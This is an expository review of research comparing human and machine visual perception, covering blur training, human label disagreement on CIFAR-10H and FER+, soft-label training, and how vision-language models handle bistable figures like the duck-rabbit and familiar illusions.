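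*Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* (2023) found that training on both blurred and sharp images made networks more tolerant of blur but did little or nothing to improve their recognition of global shape.

The likely reason is that a network trained on both sharp and blurred images still receives all the fine detail in a sharp test image, and can use detail that people miss in a short glance. Blurring the test image removes that detail. Training on blur also makes a network better at recognising blurred objects, which may change its errors in ways that don't match people's. In most of Jang and Tong's networks, this training widened the range of spatial frequencies that individual units responded to, whereas people rely on a narrow band.

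Comparing κ values between these studies exaggerates the difference between the two methods. Jang and Tong trained their networks from scratch on ImageNet photographs, while OpenCLIP was trained on a far larger collection of captioned images and had a κ of 0.28 before any blurring. To compare the methods fairly, researchers would need to train the same network with and without blur, then test both versions on sharp and blurred images.

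The noise experiment with ResNet-50 had part of this design. Adding noise at test time lowered κ from 0.24 to 0.18 and reduced accuracy from 57% to 43%, far below human accuracy. Degrading a model's input therefore doesn't guarantee more human-like errors. The benefit of blur probably depends on removing detail that people can't use while leaving enough for the model to recognise the object.

Training might also work better if it imitated more than blur. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) simulated how eyesight improves from birth to age 25. They started training on blurred, low-colour images with weak patterns removed, then gradually restored what was missing. They tested every network on sharp images. Simulating only the improvement in visual sharpness raised shape bias from 0.34 to 0.41, while simulating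 only the improvement in contrast sensitivity raised it to 0.73. It is uncertain whether κ would also rise, because Stable Diffusion had a shape bias of 0.93 but a κ of only 0.26.

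## Images on which people disagree with one another

When a sharp photograph shows an object between a cup and a bowl, or a face that could be sad or neutral, researchers usually have only the answers people gave. Reducing those answers to a single correct label discards much of the information in them.

If 60 out of 100 people call the object in an image a "cup" and 40 call it a "bowl", scoring against the majority label counts 40 reasonable answers as wrong. It also hides how little people agree, because two people chosen at random would give the same answer only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

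Error consistency isn't useful for a set of images on which people disagree. If every image splits people 60–40 and they answer independently, each person is about 60% accurate. Observed and expected agreement are then both 0.52, so the human ceiling is 0.

Researchers test whether models are more uncertain about images on which people disagree. They usually measure both human disagreement and model uncertainty with entropy, which is 0 when everyone chooses the same category or the model assigns all its probability to one category.

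### Votes on small photographs and on faces

Much of this research uses CIFAR-10H, a set of human labels for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, which are photographs only 32 pixels wide. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 labels from 2,571 people, about 51 per image. Participants chose among ten categories, such as cat, deer and truck. They had no time limit but were told to be quick as well as accurate. The researchers chose CIFAR-10 partly because people disagree more about such small images.

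FER+ consists of greyscale photographs of faces, 48 pixels wide. Up to ten people labelled each face as neutral, happy, surprised, sad, angry, disgusted, afraid or contemptuous. They disagreed far more than the people who labelled CIFAR-10. The average entropy of the votes is 0.247 on the FER+ test images, roughly that of an eight-to-two split, compared with 0.075 on CIFAR-10H.

Singh and Pakrashi fine-tuned eight ResNet, EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 networks on the training images of CIFAR-10 and FER+. Each training image had one label, which for FER+ was the majority vote. They then correlated each network's uncertainty on the test images with the entropy of the human votes. The correlations were between 0.24 and 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and between 0.41 and 0.55 on FER+. Averaging the entropy of all eight networks gave correlations of 0.36 and 0.57, only slightly higher than those of the best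 single network.

Singh and Pakrashi suggest that FER+ did better because its training labels came from several people. That's possible, but people also disagree more about faces, which leaves more variation for a network's uncertainty to correlate with.

Neither correlation has a human ceiling to compare it with. The votes are a small sample, so a different group of people would have produced somewhat different entropies for the same images. Splitting the voters on each image into two groups and correlating the two groups' entropies would show how high a correlation is realistic. Without that figure, it's hard to judge how poor a correlation of 0.57 is.

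### Unanimous models and divided people

Singh and Pakrashi also counted how often all eight networks gave the same answer, and how often all the people did.

| | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| People and models both unanimous | 33.1% | 22.8% |
| People divided, models unanimous | 50.4% | 33.5% |
| People unanimous, models divided | 2.6% | 5.2% |
| People and models both divided | 13.9% | 38.5% |

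They consider the second row the most worrying, because a system that refers only uncertain cases to a person would decide these images by itself. On CIFAR-10H, the row covers half the images. But this figure comes from comparing about 51 people with eight networks, and a large group is much less likely to be unanimous than a small one.

The difference in group size alone could produce almost the whole gap in agreement. Suppose each person and each network strays from the usual answer on a random 2% of images. All 51 people would then agree on about 36% of images (0.98⁵¹), and all eight networks would agree on about 85% (0.98⁸). The observed figures were 35.7% for people and 83.5% for the networks.

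The calculation favors the networks because people don't dissent equally often on every image. They disagree more about deer and cats, for example, than about the other categories. When dissent is concentrated on some images, eight people are unanimous less often than the calculation predicts. Researchers could find the true figure by drawing eight human votes at random for each image and counting how often all eight agree.

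Singh and Pakrashi report that most of the disputed CIFAR-10H images have an entropy well below the average of 0.075. One dissenter among 51 people gives an entropy of 0.04, and two who choose the same alternative give 0.07, so on most of these images only one or two people can have disagreed with the rest. With a single dissenter, eight people drawn from the 51 would be unanimous 84% of the time. A single dissenting vote may also be a misclick.

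The networks were nearly always right on these images. They were unanimous on 5,044 images on which people disagreed, and most networks were wrong on only eight of those. The original label may hide some real ambiguity, but a confident answer seems reasonable when 50 of 51 people call a picture a truck.

FER+ is better evidence of a mismatch because the groups are similar in size, with up to ten people and eight networks. People were unanimous on 28.0% of the faces. By the same calculation, eight people would have been unanimous on at most about 36%, while the networks were unanimous on 56.3%. The networks were also wrong more often when they agreed. People disagreed but the networks agreed on 1,195 faces, and on 103 of these the networks' answer differed from that of the human majority.

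Eight networks are still not equivalent to eight people, because the networks all learned from the same faces with the same labels, and networks trained on the same data tend to make the same errors. Their training also rewarded them for giving the majority answer with full confidence, even on faces where people's votes were split six to four.

In Singh and Pakrashi's study, networks disagreed with each other about three times as often on images that divided people as on images that didn't. The rates were 22% and 7% on CIFAR-10H, and 54% and 19% on FER+. Their conclusion that agreement between models doesn't separate disputed images from undisputed ones is therefore slightly too strong, although disagreement between networks is a weak signal that misses many disputed images.

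High model confidence is a similarly weak sign that people agree. On the half of the FER+ images with an average confidence above 95%, the mean entropy of the human votes was 0.156, the entropy of a nine-to-one vote, compared with 0.247 for all the images. People therefore still disagreed about many of these faces, though less than about the others.

Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models*, found a similarly weak relationship. They tried six ways of estimating a network's uncertainty, and the best correlations with human disagreement were 0.24 on CIFAR-10H and 0.35 on ImageNet-16H, a set of photographs with added noise. They describe this as no correlation, although both values were statistically significant. The correlation was close to zero on CIFAR-N, another set of human labels for CIFAR images. The small number of labels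 per image in CIFAR-N can't fully explain this, because ImageNet-16H also has only a few.

### Images made to be ambiguous

Few ordinary photographs split people evenly over what they show. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated handwritten digits that were ambiguous to neural networks and tested whether people also disagreed about them.

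A network's decision boundary between 3 and 7 consists of the images to which it gives the two digits equal probability. To find images near such a boundary, Wei and colleagues used a diffusion model trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. After each step of noise removal, the researchers changed the pixels slightly to bring the image closer to the boundary:

new image = denoised image − γ∇ℓ

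Here ℓ is a loss that measures how far the network's answer is from the intended one, ∇ℓ is the direction of pixel change that increases the loss fastest, and γ sets the size of the change.

Two kinds of loss guided the generation of the images. In uncertainty guidance, the loss is lowest when one network assigns 50% probability to each of two digits, such as 3 and 7. In controversial guidance, it is lowest when one network classifies the image as a 3 and another classifies it as a 7, both with high confidence.

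Changing pixels to confuse a network often produces noise that people can't read. The diffusion model counteracts this by pulling each image back towards ordinary handwriting. Wei and colleagues also asked people whether generated images looked like digits at all, trained another network to predict their answers, and used that network's score to steer image generation.

The researchers made 20,000 images with five types of classifier and showed them to 400 people online, who had unlimited time to choose a digit. They excluded the 154 participants who scored below 70% on ten ordinary digits. The resulting dataset, variMNIST, contains 116,715 trials from 246 people on 19,943 images, or about six answers per image.

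On nearly 80% of the images, at least 80% of the answers were one or both of the intended digits. But people often all chose the same one, so about half the images had an entropy close to 0. Wei and colleagues counted an image as a success if at least 80% of the answers went to the two intended digits and each received at least 10%. With six answers per image, one answer for the other digit is enough to meet the second condition.

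Success also depended heavily on the pair of digits. It was above 35% for 1 and 7, 1 and 2, and 4 and 9, but below 3% for 1 and 8, 2 and 9, and 7 and 8. Networks and people therefore share some boundaries between digits but not others. People took longer to answer when they disagreed (the correlation between entropy and response time was 0.55), so the disagreement probably wasn't all carelessness.

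Before any training on human answers, the entropy of a small VGG network had a correlation of only 0.08 with human disagreement. The choice of images lowered this figure, because the researchers had designed a fifth of them to make VGG classify them as one digit with high confidence while steering another network towards a different digit. VGG's entropy was bound to be low on those images, whether or not people disagreed about them.

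A different set of artificial digits gives clearer evidence that ambiguity for a network differs from ambiguity for people. Ambiguous-MNIST contains blends of two digits, with labels that come from a classifier's probabilities. For *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) had about six people relabel each of 2,484 of these images. The most common human answer differed from the classifier's top label on about 33% of them, compared with 3% of a sample of ordinary MNIST digits. The researchers chose both samples to include many difficult images, so the figures don't apply to the full collections.

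Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability*, applied uncertainty guidance to faces with six possible expressions. They showed each face for 200 milliseconds and kept 22,450 trials from 66 people, covering 1,678 images. People disagreed about the vast majority of the faces.

The disagreement about the faces is less impressive than it sounds, because each face received about 13 answers, twice as many as each digit, which made unanimity less likely. People also disagree about most of the ordinary faces in FER+, so without a comparison group of ordinary faces, the experiment can't show how much of the disagreement came from the boundary sampling.

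### Predicting the answers of one person

A divided vote could mean that people differ from one another or that each person's answers vary from trial to trial. The variMNIST experiment can partly distinguish these explanations because each participant answered almost 500 questions. If people differ in stable ways, a network should be able to learn an individual's habits from some of that person's answers and predict the rest.

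Wei and colleagues first trained their networks on the whole group's answers. This raised the networks' accuracy in predicting people's answers by about 20 percentage points, and VGG's entropy correlation rose from 0.08 to 0.74. They then trained a separate copy of each network with extra weight on one person's answers. Accuracy in predicting that person's answers rose by about another 5 points on average and improved for 241 of the 246 participants. Most of the gain came from images on which people disagreed.

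Some of the disagreement therefore comes from lasting differences between people, although most of the improvement came from learning what people have in common. The test can't show what these differences are. One participant may see the shapes differently from another, or click "1" more often than "7" when unsure.

A second experiment used these personal networks to create disagreement between particular people. Eighteen participants each answered 500 trials in a laboratory, and the researchers trained a network on each person's answers. For each of 18 pairs, they generated about 180 images with controversial guidance, steering one person's network towards one digit and the other's towards a different one.

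The two people chose different target digits about 3 percentage points more often than on the first set of images. When they did, each person chose the digit predicted for them about 12 points more often. The second increase is stronger evidence of individual differences, because an image that was only more ambiguous would produce the predicted pair of answers and the reverse equally often.

Wei and colleagues also sorted participants into eight groups by how well one person's network predicted another person's answers. Networks predicted answers better within groups than between them, but that follows largely from how the researchers formed the groups. Predicting new answers from the same people would better test whether the groups are real.

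The gains from personal training were smaller on other kinds of image, at about 2 points on generated pictures from nine ImageNet categories and 1 to 3.5 points on the faces that Deng and colleagues used. Training on the group's answers to the faces had a much larger effect on uncertainty. For a network called DAN, it raised the correlation between model entropy and human entropy from 0.26 to 0.85.

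### Training on the full spread of human labels

Networks normally learn from one label per image. For the cup that divides people 60–40, training then minimises −log q, where q is the probability the network gives to "cup". This loss is lowest at q = 1, so the network learns to be certain. Training on the full spread of labels replaces it with

loss = −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.6. The network therefore learns to reproduce the proportions of the human vote.

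Peterson and colleagues created CIFAR-10H for this purpose. In 2019 they trained eight network designs on its images, once with the original labels and once with the full human votes. Training on the votes raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images and from 49.4% to 51.4% on less familiar images, such as a zebra that the network had to label as a horse. Networks trained on the votes were also much less confident when they were wrong.

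These gains could have come from training on how divided people were, from correcting wrong labels, or both. Pavlovic and colleagues separated these effects by training small networks on the original labels, on the new majority labels, and on the full votes. On the ambiguous digits that divided people, correcting the labels raised accuracy by 0.7 to 4.4 points, and using the full votes added another 4.4 to 6.3 points. On ordinary digits, correcting the labels made little difference, and using the full votes added between 1 and 5 points.

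The full votes had a larger effect on uncertainty than on accuracy. Pavlovic and colleagues used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the D in the formula for the Jensen-Shannon divergence, to measure how far the networks' probabilities were from the human votes. For the most capable of their three networks, the Kullback-Leibler divergence fell from 0.91 to 0.48 on ambiguous digits that divided people. It hardly changed on images that didn't divide people.

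*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared majority labels with full votes on 1,103 CIFAR-10H images chosen to cover the whole range of human disagreement. Accuracy was almost the same with the majority label (78.5%) as with the full votes (78.1%), but using the full votes reduced the divergence from the human votes from 0.60 to 0.41.

In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) used the whole collection and found that accuracy rose slightly, from 85.7% to 86.9%. The calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and how often it is right, fell from 0.070 to 0.019.

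Both studies, and the earlier one by Mendes and colleagues, also measured whether the networks became more uncertain about the images that divided people.

| Correlation between model and human entropy | Single labels | Full votes |
|---|---|---|
| Mendes and colleagues, CIFAR-10H | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, CIFAR-10H | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Singh and colleagues, 1,103 CIFAR-10H images | 0.35 | 0.49 |
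| Mendes and colleagues, ImageNet-16H | 0.34 | 0.47 |

The rows are hard to compare because the studies used different networks and did not all use the same type of correlation. But every row shows an improvement of 0.10 to 0.14.

The main reason to train a network on human votes is to make its uncertainty more like people's. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh got their highest accuracy, 88.2%, with mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels and needs no record of how people voted. However, mixup's calibration error was 0.098 and its entropy correlation with people was only 0.25, both worse than with ordinary majority labels.

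Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also trained on individual human answers instead of vote proportions, drawing one answer at random for each image at the start of every pass through the data. If 60% of people called an image a cup and 40% called it a bowl, its label was "cup" in about 60% of passes and "bowl" in about 40%. The results were statistically indistinguishable from those of training on the proportions directly.

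Fifty answers per image may not be necessary either. Pavlovic and colleagues had only about six and still found clear benefits. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh trained on CIFAR-10H and measured the loss against the full votes. The loss was 0.73 when they trained on the majority label, 0.59 with five votes per image and 0.51 with all the votes, so five votes gave more than half of the benefit of using them all.

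The entropy correlation improved far less on CIFAR-10H than on variMNIST, where it rose from 0.08 to 0.74. One likely reason is that CIFAR-10H contains so little disagreement. If only one of 51 people disagrees about an image, that vote may be an accident, which no network could predict from the image.

Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, adjusted the confidence of networks after training. Fitting the adjustment to human votes instead of single labels reduced the squared error against the votes by only 0.002 to 0.003 on CIFAR-10H. The average reduction was 0.079 on sentence pairs with 100 human judgements each, where people disagree much more. The image collection FER+ leaves more room for improvement than CIFAR-10H, and its 28,558 training images already have several votes each.

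## Bistable figures such as the duck-rabbit

Neither answer to the duck-rabbit is wrong, so researchers compare which interpretation people and models prefer and what makes them switch. On many figures, vision-language models prefer different interpretations than people do, but rotating the picture or adding a verbal hint shifts the models' answers in human-like directions. No published study seems to have tested, figure by figure, whether people and models choose the same interpretation.

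### What people see

Someone who keeps looking at a Necker cube sees it switch between two orientations every few seconds (*Novel method to measure temporal windows based on eye movements during viewing of the Necker cube*, 2020). The switching is roughly regular, but Choi, Lee and Paik (2020) note in an abstract for the *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* that its speed differs from person to person.

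The cause of the switches is still unclear. The neurons that support one interpretation may tire and let the other take over. Random activity in the brain, or small visual cues that the viewer doesn't notice, may also contribute. Hermann von Helmholtz wrote in 1866 that he could fully control what he saw by paying attention to one interpretation. Most people have less control, and *Elucidating unconscious processing with instrumental hypnosis* (2014) treats the involuntary switches as a drawback for experimenters.

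Turning the duck-rabbit slightly can change which animal people see. People also tend to look at different parts of the drawing when they see the duck than when they see the rabbit, but this doesn't show whether the gaze causes the interpretation or follows it. According to *Priming and reversals of the perceived ambiguous orientation of a structure-from-motion shape* (2022), placing unambiguous cubes on either side of a Necker cube can also influence how people see it.

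*Learning what to expect (in visual perception)* (2013) distinguishes between contextual and structural expectations. Contextual expectations are temporary and apply only in a particular situation. In a 1993 study, for example, people were more likely to see the duck-rabbit as a rabbit at Easter than in October. Structural expectations are lasting and apply to almost everything a person sees. They come from long experience or may be innate. One is that light comes from above, which is why shading can make a flat shape look like a bump or a dimple. People may similarly tend to see the Necker cube from above because they usually see boxes that way.

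Some of these influences might change only where people look or which answer they report. In *Changing What You See by Changing What You Know*, Lupyan (2017) accepts this for some cases but argues that it can't explain all of them. He considers attention one of the ways knowledge changes perception itself.

A model that gives one answer to a still image can show a preference, respond to rotation or a verbal hint, and name one interpretation or both, but it can't show switching between them. Its answer may change if a user asks it to look again or if it picks its words partly at random. Takatsuki and colleagues point out, however, that the model is still working from the same encoding of the same picture. Its answer is therefore most naturally compared with the interpretation a person sees first.

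### Preferences of twelve models

Panagopoulou and colleagues ran the first broad test in 2024, with 29 bistable figures and twelve vision-language models from six families. Besides the four classic types, the figures included a tree whose outline forms a lion and a gorilla, and a raven that can also be seen as a bear. They made 116 altered copies of each figure by changing its brightness or adding a colour tint, and also rotated the figures in steps of 10 degrees.

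Most models clearly preferred one interpretation. On average, they strongly favoured two faces over the Rubin vase. They moderately favoured the duck over the rabbit, and a cube seen from above over one seen from below. Their preferences for the young or old woman were more mixed.

The Idefics models and the larger LLaVA-1.5 model had more balanced preferences, but they also gave similar probabilities for different drawings of the same type. The balance may therefore come from a weak response to the drawings rather than from good evidence for both interpretations, in which case it may not resemble disagreement among people.

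Changing the brightness or tint of the figures had little effect on most models. Panagopoulou and colleagues see this as a difference from people, because according to some theories, subtle visual cues trigger people to switch between interpretations. The argument is weak, since nobody showed the tinted figures to people, and there is no obvious reason why a blue duck-rabbit should look more like a duck than a grey one.

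At full strength, the tint produced a monochrome image, and most models still had similar preferences. If the drawing was no longer visible, the preferences must have come from the words. A language model may assign a higher probability to "two faces" than to "vase", whatever the picture shows. Researchers could measure this bias by scoring the same labels with a blank picture, and then subtract it.

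Other results suggest that language matters too. Versions of BLIP-2 trained on the same images and captions, but with different language models, had almost opposite preferences on some figures. Replacing the labels with synonyms usually made little difference. But on a figure that can be seen as a grimacing face or a beggar, it shifted preferences sharply towards the face, probably because one of the new labels was the rarer word "panhandler". Changing the question considerably altered some models' answers but barely moved the average over all models.

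Rotation had a much larger effect than tint or brightness. On the duck-rabbit and the Rubin vase, it often changed different models' preferences in the same way.

The best evidence for comparing the models with people comes from eight versions of the Rubin vase that Takashima, Fujii and Shiina had shown to 70 people in 2012. People tended to see faces in two versions where the areas forming the profiles were not uniform, and a vase in two versions where the faces formed a continuous background. The models also favored faces in the first pair, but just as strongly in two versions with uniform profiles. They did not favor the vase where people did, and no individual model reproduced the human pattern.

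The human data for the other figures are much weaker. Panagopoulou and colleagues asked three students at an American institution which interpretation they saw first. If people were evenly divided on a figure, three of them would still all agree a quarter of the time. Three students are too few to establish what people usually see, so the poor match between their answers and the models' preferences is only weak evidence that the models differ from people.

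The CLIP results may reflect a programming error. The study included three CLIP models, which differed in their training data or in the size of the patches into which they cut the image. All three gave exactly the same probabilities on the original figures. Panagopoulou and colleagues also report identical behaviour across the altered figures for two models trained on 400 million and 2 billion captioned images, and they attribute it to the shared architecture. But separately trained networks with the same architecture normally give at least slightly different probabilities, so an error such as loading the same model twice seems more likely. Until someone repeats the test, the CLIP results warrant caution, including the finding that CLIP was unusually sensitive to tint and brightness.

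### Answers from memory

The duck-rabbit is over a century old, and the web contains many copies of it with explanations. A model could give a plausible answer by recognising the drawing, without using the details that lead people to see a duck or a rabbit.

*The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) tested for this kind of recall by pairing ten well-known illusions and ambiguous figures with ordinary pictures that resembled them. The duck-rabbit was paired with a plain duck, and two equal lines that look different in length were paired with two lines that really did differ. Ullman showed the pictures to eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini.

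These three models usually recognised the real illusions, but they also treated most of the ordinary look-alikes as illusions, and nearly all of them when the question began with "In the following visual illusion". They even described some very simple control pictures as illusions. The test had only one picture of each kind per illusion, no human participants, and one person scoring the answers, so it shows that the problem exists but gives only a rough idea of how common it was.

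*Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features of Illusions?* (Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger version with 28 genuine and 28 fake illusions of size, colour and similar features. The models had to say both how each picture looked and how it really was, and 52 people did the same for a sample of the pictures. GPT-4o got both answers right for 75% of the genuine illusions, Claude 3.5 for 61% and people for 62.5%. On the fake versions of the illusions each model had got right, GPT-4o got both answers right for 14% and Claude 3.5 for none, while people got both right for all the fakes.

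The models typically answered that two shapes were the same size when one was plainly larger. This is consistent with recall of the famous versions, in which the shapes are equal. But a model that answers "the same" too often for any reason would produce a similar result, especially since the researchers selected fakes whose genuine versions the model had answered correctly. When they removed the surrounding shapes that create the illusion, Claude 3.5 still got only 12% correct, while GPT-4o improved to 52%, so recall explains GPT-4o's errors better than Claude's.

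*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found differences between models when it tested 15 newer ones on 27 illusions. It altered the drawings so that the familiar answer became wrong. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 92% on the originals to 4% on the altered versions. With the elements that create the illusion removed, its accuracy fell only from 97% to 52%. GPT-5 could therefore often detect such differences, but it missed them when the picture resembled a famous illusion. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no sign of relying on the familiar answer, as it did slightly better on the altered drawings (51%) than on the originals (46%).

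Telling GPT-5 to ignore prior knowledge raised its accuracy on altered drawings of size illusions by 64 points but lowered it on the originals by 84. Sun and colleagues interpret this as a switch from recall to visual analysis. However, a model that compared the shapes accurately would get the originals right too. GPT-5 may have mostly switched its default answer from "the same" to "different".

Apart from Ullman's duck, these experiments used illusions with a correct answer, not bistable figures. They still give researchers good reason to test models on figures that didn't exist when the models were trained.

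### New figures with matched controls

Takatsuki and colleagues used the familiar duck-rabbit and 50 newly generated figures. They tested five LLaVA models in detail and four other models more briefly. The LLaVA models all use the same CLIP image encoder, so their agreement is less impressive than agreement between five unrelated models would be.

The new figures are visual anagrams, pictures that show different things when rotated. The researchers used a diffusion model to generate 100 candidates, each meant to look like a duck's head in one orientation and a rabbit's head after a 90-degree turn. They asked GPT-5-nano to name the animal five times per orientation and kept the 50 figures for which at least four of the five answers were correct in both orientations. For each figure, they also made a picture of a separate duck and rabbit in the same style, then erased each animal in turn to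 get one picture of only the duck and one of only the rabbit.

The models preferred the duck in the original duck-rabbit, but a slight rotation made them prefer the rabbit. Depending on the model, 37 to 44 of the new figures also had a clear angle at which the preference reversed. The preference did not reverse for the pictures with two separate animals.

The reversal in the new figures is not strong evidence of human-like vision, because the researchers made and selected the figures to look like different animals at different angles. Any model that can recognise both animals should change its answer somewhere in between. A better test would be whether it switches at the same angle as people, but no people took part in the experiment.

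The researchers next moved a small red circle across the duck-rabbit. The LLaVA models became more likely to answer "duck" when the circle was near the duck's beak and "rabbit" when it was near the rabbit's mouth. These regions roughly matched where people in an earlier study had looked while seeing each animal. Two of the other four models also became more likely to answer "rabbit" when the circle was near the rabbit's mouth, while the other two matched the human pattern less clearly. The circle is only a loose substitute for gaze, since the model still receives the whole picture in equal detail.

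Adding a verbal hint such as "It starts with 'r'" or "It's Easter" also made "rabbit" or "bunny" more probable. To test whether the model was following the hint without using the picture, Takatsuki and colleagues gave the same hints with pictures of only the other animal. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, first-letter hints raised the probability of the suggested animal to between 23% and 43% on ambiguous figures, but only to between 3% and 5% when that animal wasn't in the picture. When the picture showed only a rabbit, the hint "It starts with 'd'" produced more answers such as "deer", "dog" and "donkey", but hardly any "duck" answers.

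The picture therefore limits a hint's effect. But a person told that the answer starts with "r" might say "rabbit" while still seeing a duck, so a change of answer doesn't prove a change in perception. In SmolVLM, even the strongest first-letter hint changed the probability of a rabbit answer by less than one percentage point, compared with roughly 10 to 40 points in the other models.

### One animal or two

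Takatsuki and colleagues asked the models to name every animal in the picture, so the models could have named both the duck and the rabbit. They took the eight most probable continuations of the answer and added up the probability of those that named more than one animal. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the total was only about 10% on the new figures near the point of balance, where duck and rabbit were equally likely to be named first. It was at least 98% on the pictures with two separate animals, so the model was able to list two.

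When asked how many objects were in the picture, the five LLaVA models usually answered "1" for the ambiguous figures and "2" for the pictures with two animals. This suggests that the models treat the duck and rabbit as two possible names for a single object.

The figure of a raven and a bear was an exception. Counting both animals is more reasonable here because it is a figure-ground image, like the Rubin vase, in which the two animals occupy different areas instead of sharing the same outline.

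| Model | Probability of answering "1" object, Raven-Bear | Naming several animals, Raven-Bear | Naming several animals, new figures at balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 18% | 51% | 12% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 35% | 43% | 3% |
| LLaVA-1.6 (Vicuna) | 60% | 45% | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 (Mistral) | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT | 84% | 0% | 0% |

The two models that were most confident of seeing one object never named both animals, while the other three named both about half the time. The Vicuna version does not fit this pattern exactly, and the pattern comes from five related models and one picture.

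Naming one animal also matches human perception less closely than it seems to. People see one interpretation at a time, but someone who knows the duck-rabbit may well name both animals when asked to list them. When the models were told "There are two animals", the probability of naming several animals rose to between 37% and 56% in the two LLaVA-1.5 models, but hardly changed in three of the models from outside the LLaVA family.

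### What happens inside LLaVA

LLaVA turns a picture into a grid of image tokens, each initially representing a small patch. A language model then processes these together with the words of the question. Takatsuki and colleagues used the logit lens to examine the image tokens inside the language model. This method treats a token's intermediate state as if it were the final output and reads off the most probable word.

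On the duck-rabbit, some patches produced "bird" and others "rabbit", so both interpretations were present at once in different parts of the image, even when the model named only one. When the researchers set the tokens for one animal to zero, the probability of naming that animal fell almost to nothing, which shows that the model was using those tokens for its answer.

Rotating the picture or moving the red circle changed the balance between bird patches and rabbit patches, and the model's final answer broadly followed it. These visual cues seem to work by changing the evidence in the image tokens.

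Takatsuki and colleagues found that the influence of a verbal hint passed mostly through the text, from the word containing the clue to the position where the model produces its answer. They had expected hints to work by changing which image tokens the model used. To test this, they took a run with a useful hint and replaced the parts of its calculation that select image tokens with those from a run with an uninformative hint. This should have removed the hint's effect if it depended on that selection, but it removed only about 3%.

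Verbal hints may work differently in LLaVA and in people, even when they shift answers in the same direction. Lupyan argues that knowledge changes what people see partly by directing their attention. In LLaVA, a hint hardly changes which parts of the picture influence the answer, so it acts more like a bias toward one of two words that the picture already supports.

The researchers also tested whether counting helps explain why the models name only one animal. They inserted single image tokens from a picture of two animals into the ambiguous figure. A few of these tokens, most of which were not the ones that produced "bird" or "rabbit", made the model more likely both to count two objects and to continue its answer with "and". Counting and naming one animal therefore seem to share part of their mechanism. In Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT, however, some tokens affected the likelihood of "and" without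 affecting the count, so counting isn't the whole explanation.

### Preferences and shifts

Panagopoulou and colleagues conclude that models differ from people, while Takatsuki and colleagues emphasise the similarities. These conclusions are compatible because the studies compared different things. Suppose a slight rotation raises the share of people who see a rabbit from 40% to 60%, and raises a model's probability of "rabbit" from 5% to 15%. The model's probability is far below the human share at both angles, but the rotation shifts both in the same direction.

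Matching the direction of a human shift is a fairly easy test for a model. There are only two possible answers, so a cue that has any effect must favour one of them, and the model has an even chance of shifting the same way as people by luck. A match is more convincing when it holds across many different cues, or when the size of the shift also matches.

The two studies also changed the wording differently. Panagopoulou and colleagues used different questions or synonyms that should have made no difference, so large changes in the answers were a weakness. Takatsuki and colleagues added hints that favoured one animal, so the answers were expected to change. A model can respond sensibly to hints and still be too sensitive to irrelevant wording.

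Neither study compared individual people's answers with a model's across many figures. The closest experiment is probably in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (Hu, DuTell and colleagues, 2026). They used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make 300 images mixing a duck and a rabbit. The mixing parameter α is 0 for a pure duck prompt and 1 for a pure rabbit prompt. They used five values of α from 0.3 to 0.7 and six settings for how strictly the generator followed the prompt, with ten images for each combination. Nineteen people saw every image for half a second and chose "duck" or "rabbit".

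Hu and colleagues described the answers with an S-shaped curve:

P(rabbit | α) = λ + (1 − 2λ) / (1 + exp(−β(α − PSE)))

The point of subjective equality (PSE) is the mixture at which both answers are equally likely. β determines how steeply the curve rises, and λ allows for wrong answers even when the image is clear.

They fitted the same curve to eight networks trained on ImageNet, including ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. People's point of equality was between 0.47 and 0.49, depending on the generator setting. The networks' points were always lower, between 0.36 and 0.46, so they needed less rabbit in the mixture to answer "rabbit". At a typical setting, these curves imply a person would call an equal mixture a rabbit about 60% of the time, while ResNet-50 would do so about 90% of the time.

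The networks had almost no trouble with pictures of pure ducks and rabbits, so this wasn't a general failure to recognise either animal. The available labels may have contributed. The researchers used three ImageNet categories for rabbits but only two for ducks, the drake and the red-breasted merganser, so the networks might have assigned too little probability to a generated duck that resembled neither. The difference between people and networks was smaller for mixtures of an elephant and a rabbit.

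Hu and colleagues also report that the networks' curves were generally steeper than people's. This finding is less certain because most of the reported average slopes lie outside their own 95% confidence intervals.

The curves combine all the images with the same mixture and generator setting, so they can't show whether people and networks chose "rabbit" for the same images. But everyone saw the same 300 images, so the researchers could calculate this from the answers they already have. That comparison still wouldn't fully settle the question for bistable figures, because a mixture can look like an odd hybrid instead of a figure that can be seen as either a complete duck or a complete rabbit.

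### An experiment with individual answers

A direct test would need several hundred new bistable figures, each shown to the same people and models. Repeating the duck-rabbit hundreds of times wouldn't work, because κ computed on answers depends on differences between figures.

Visual anagrams would be a good starting point, provided people confirm both interpretations. The figures should include many pairs of objects, because a test with only ducks and rabbits might mainly measure one bias. Necker cubes are easy to adjust but less varied. *How Long short-term memory artificial neural network, synthetic data, and fine-tuning improve the classification of raw EEG data* (2026), for example, changed the brightness of the cube's inner lines to make its orientation more or less clear. Such cubes could show how strongly people and models respond to brightness, but they differ in few other ways on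 which observers could agree.

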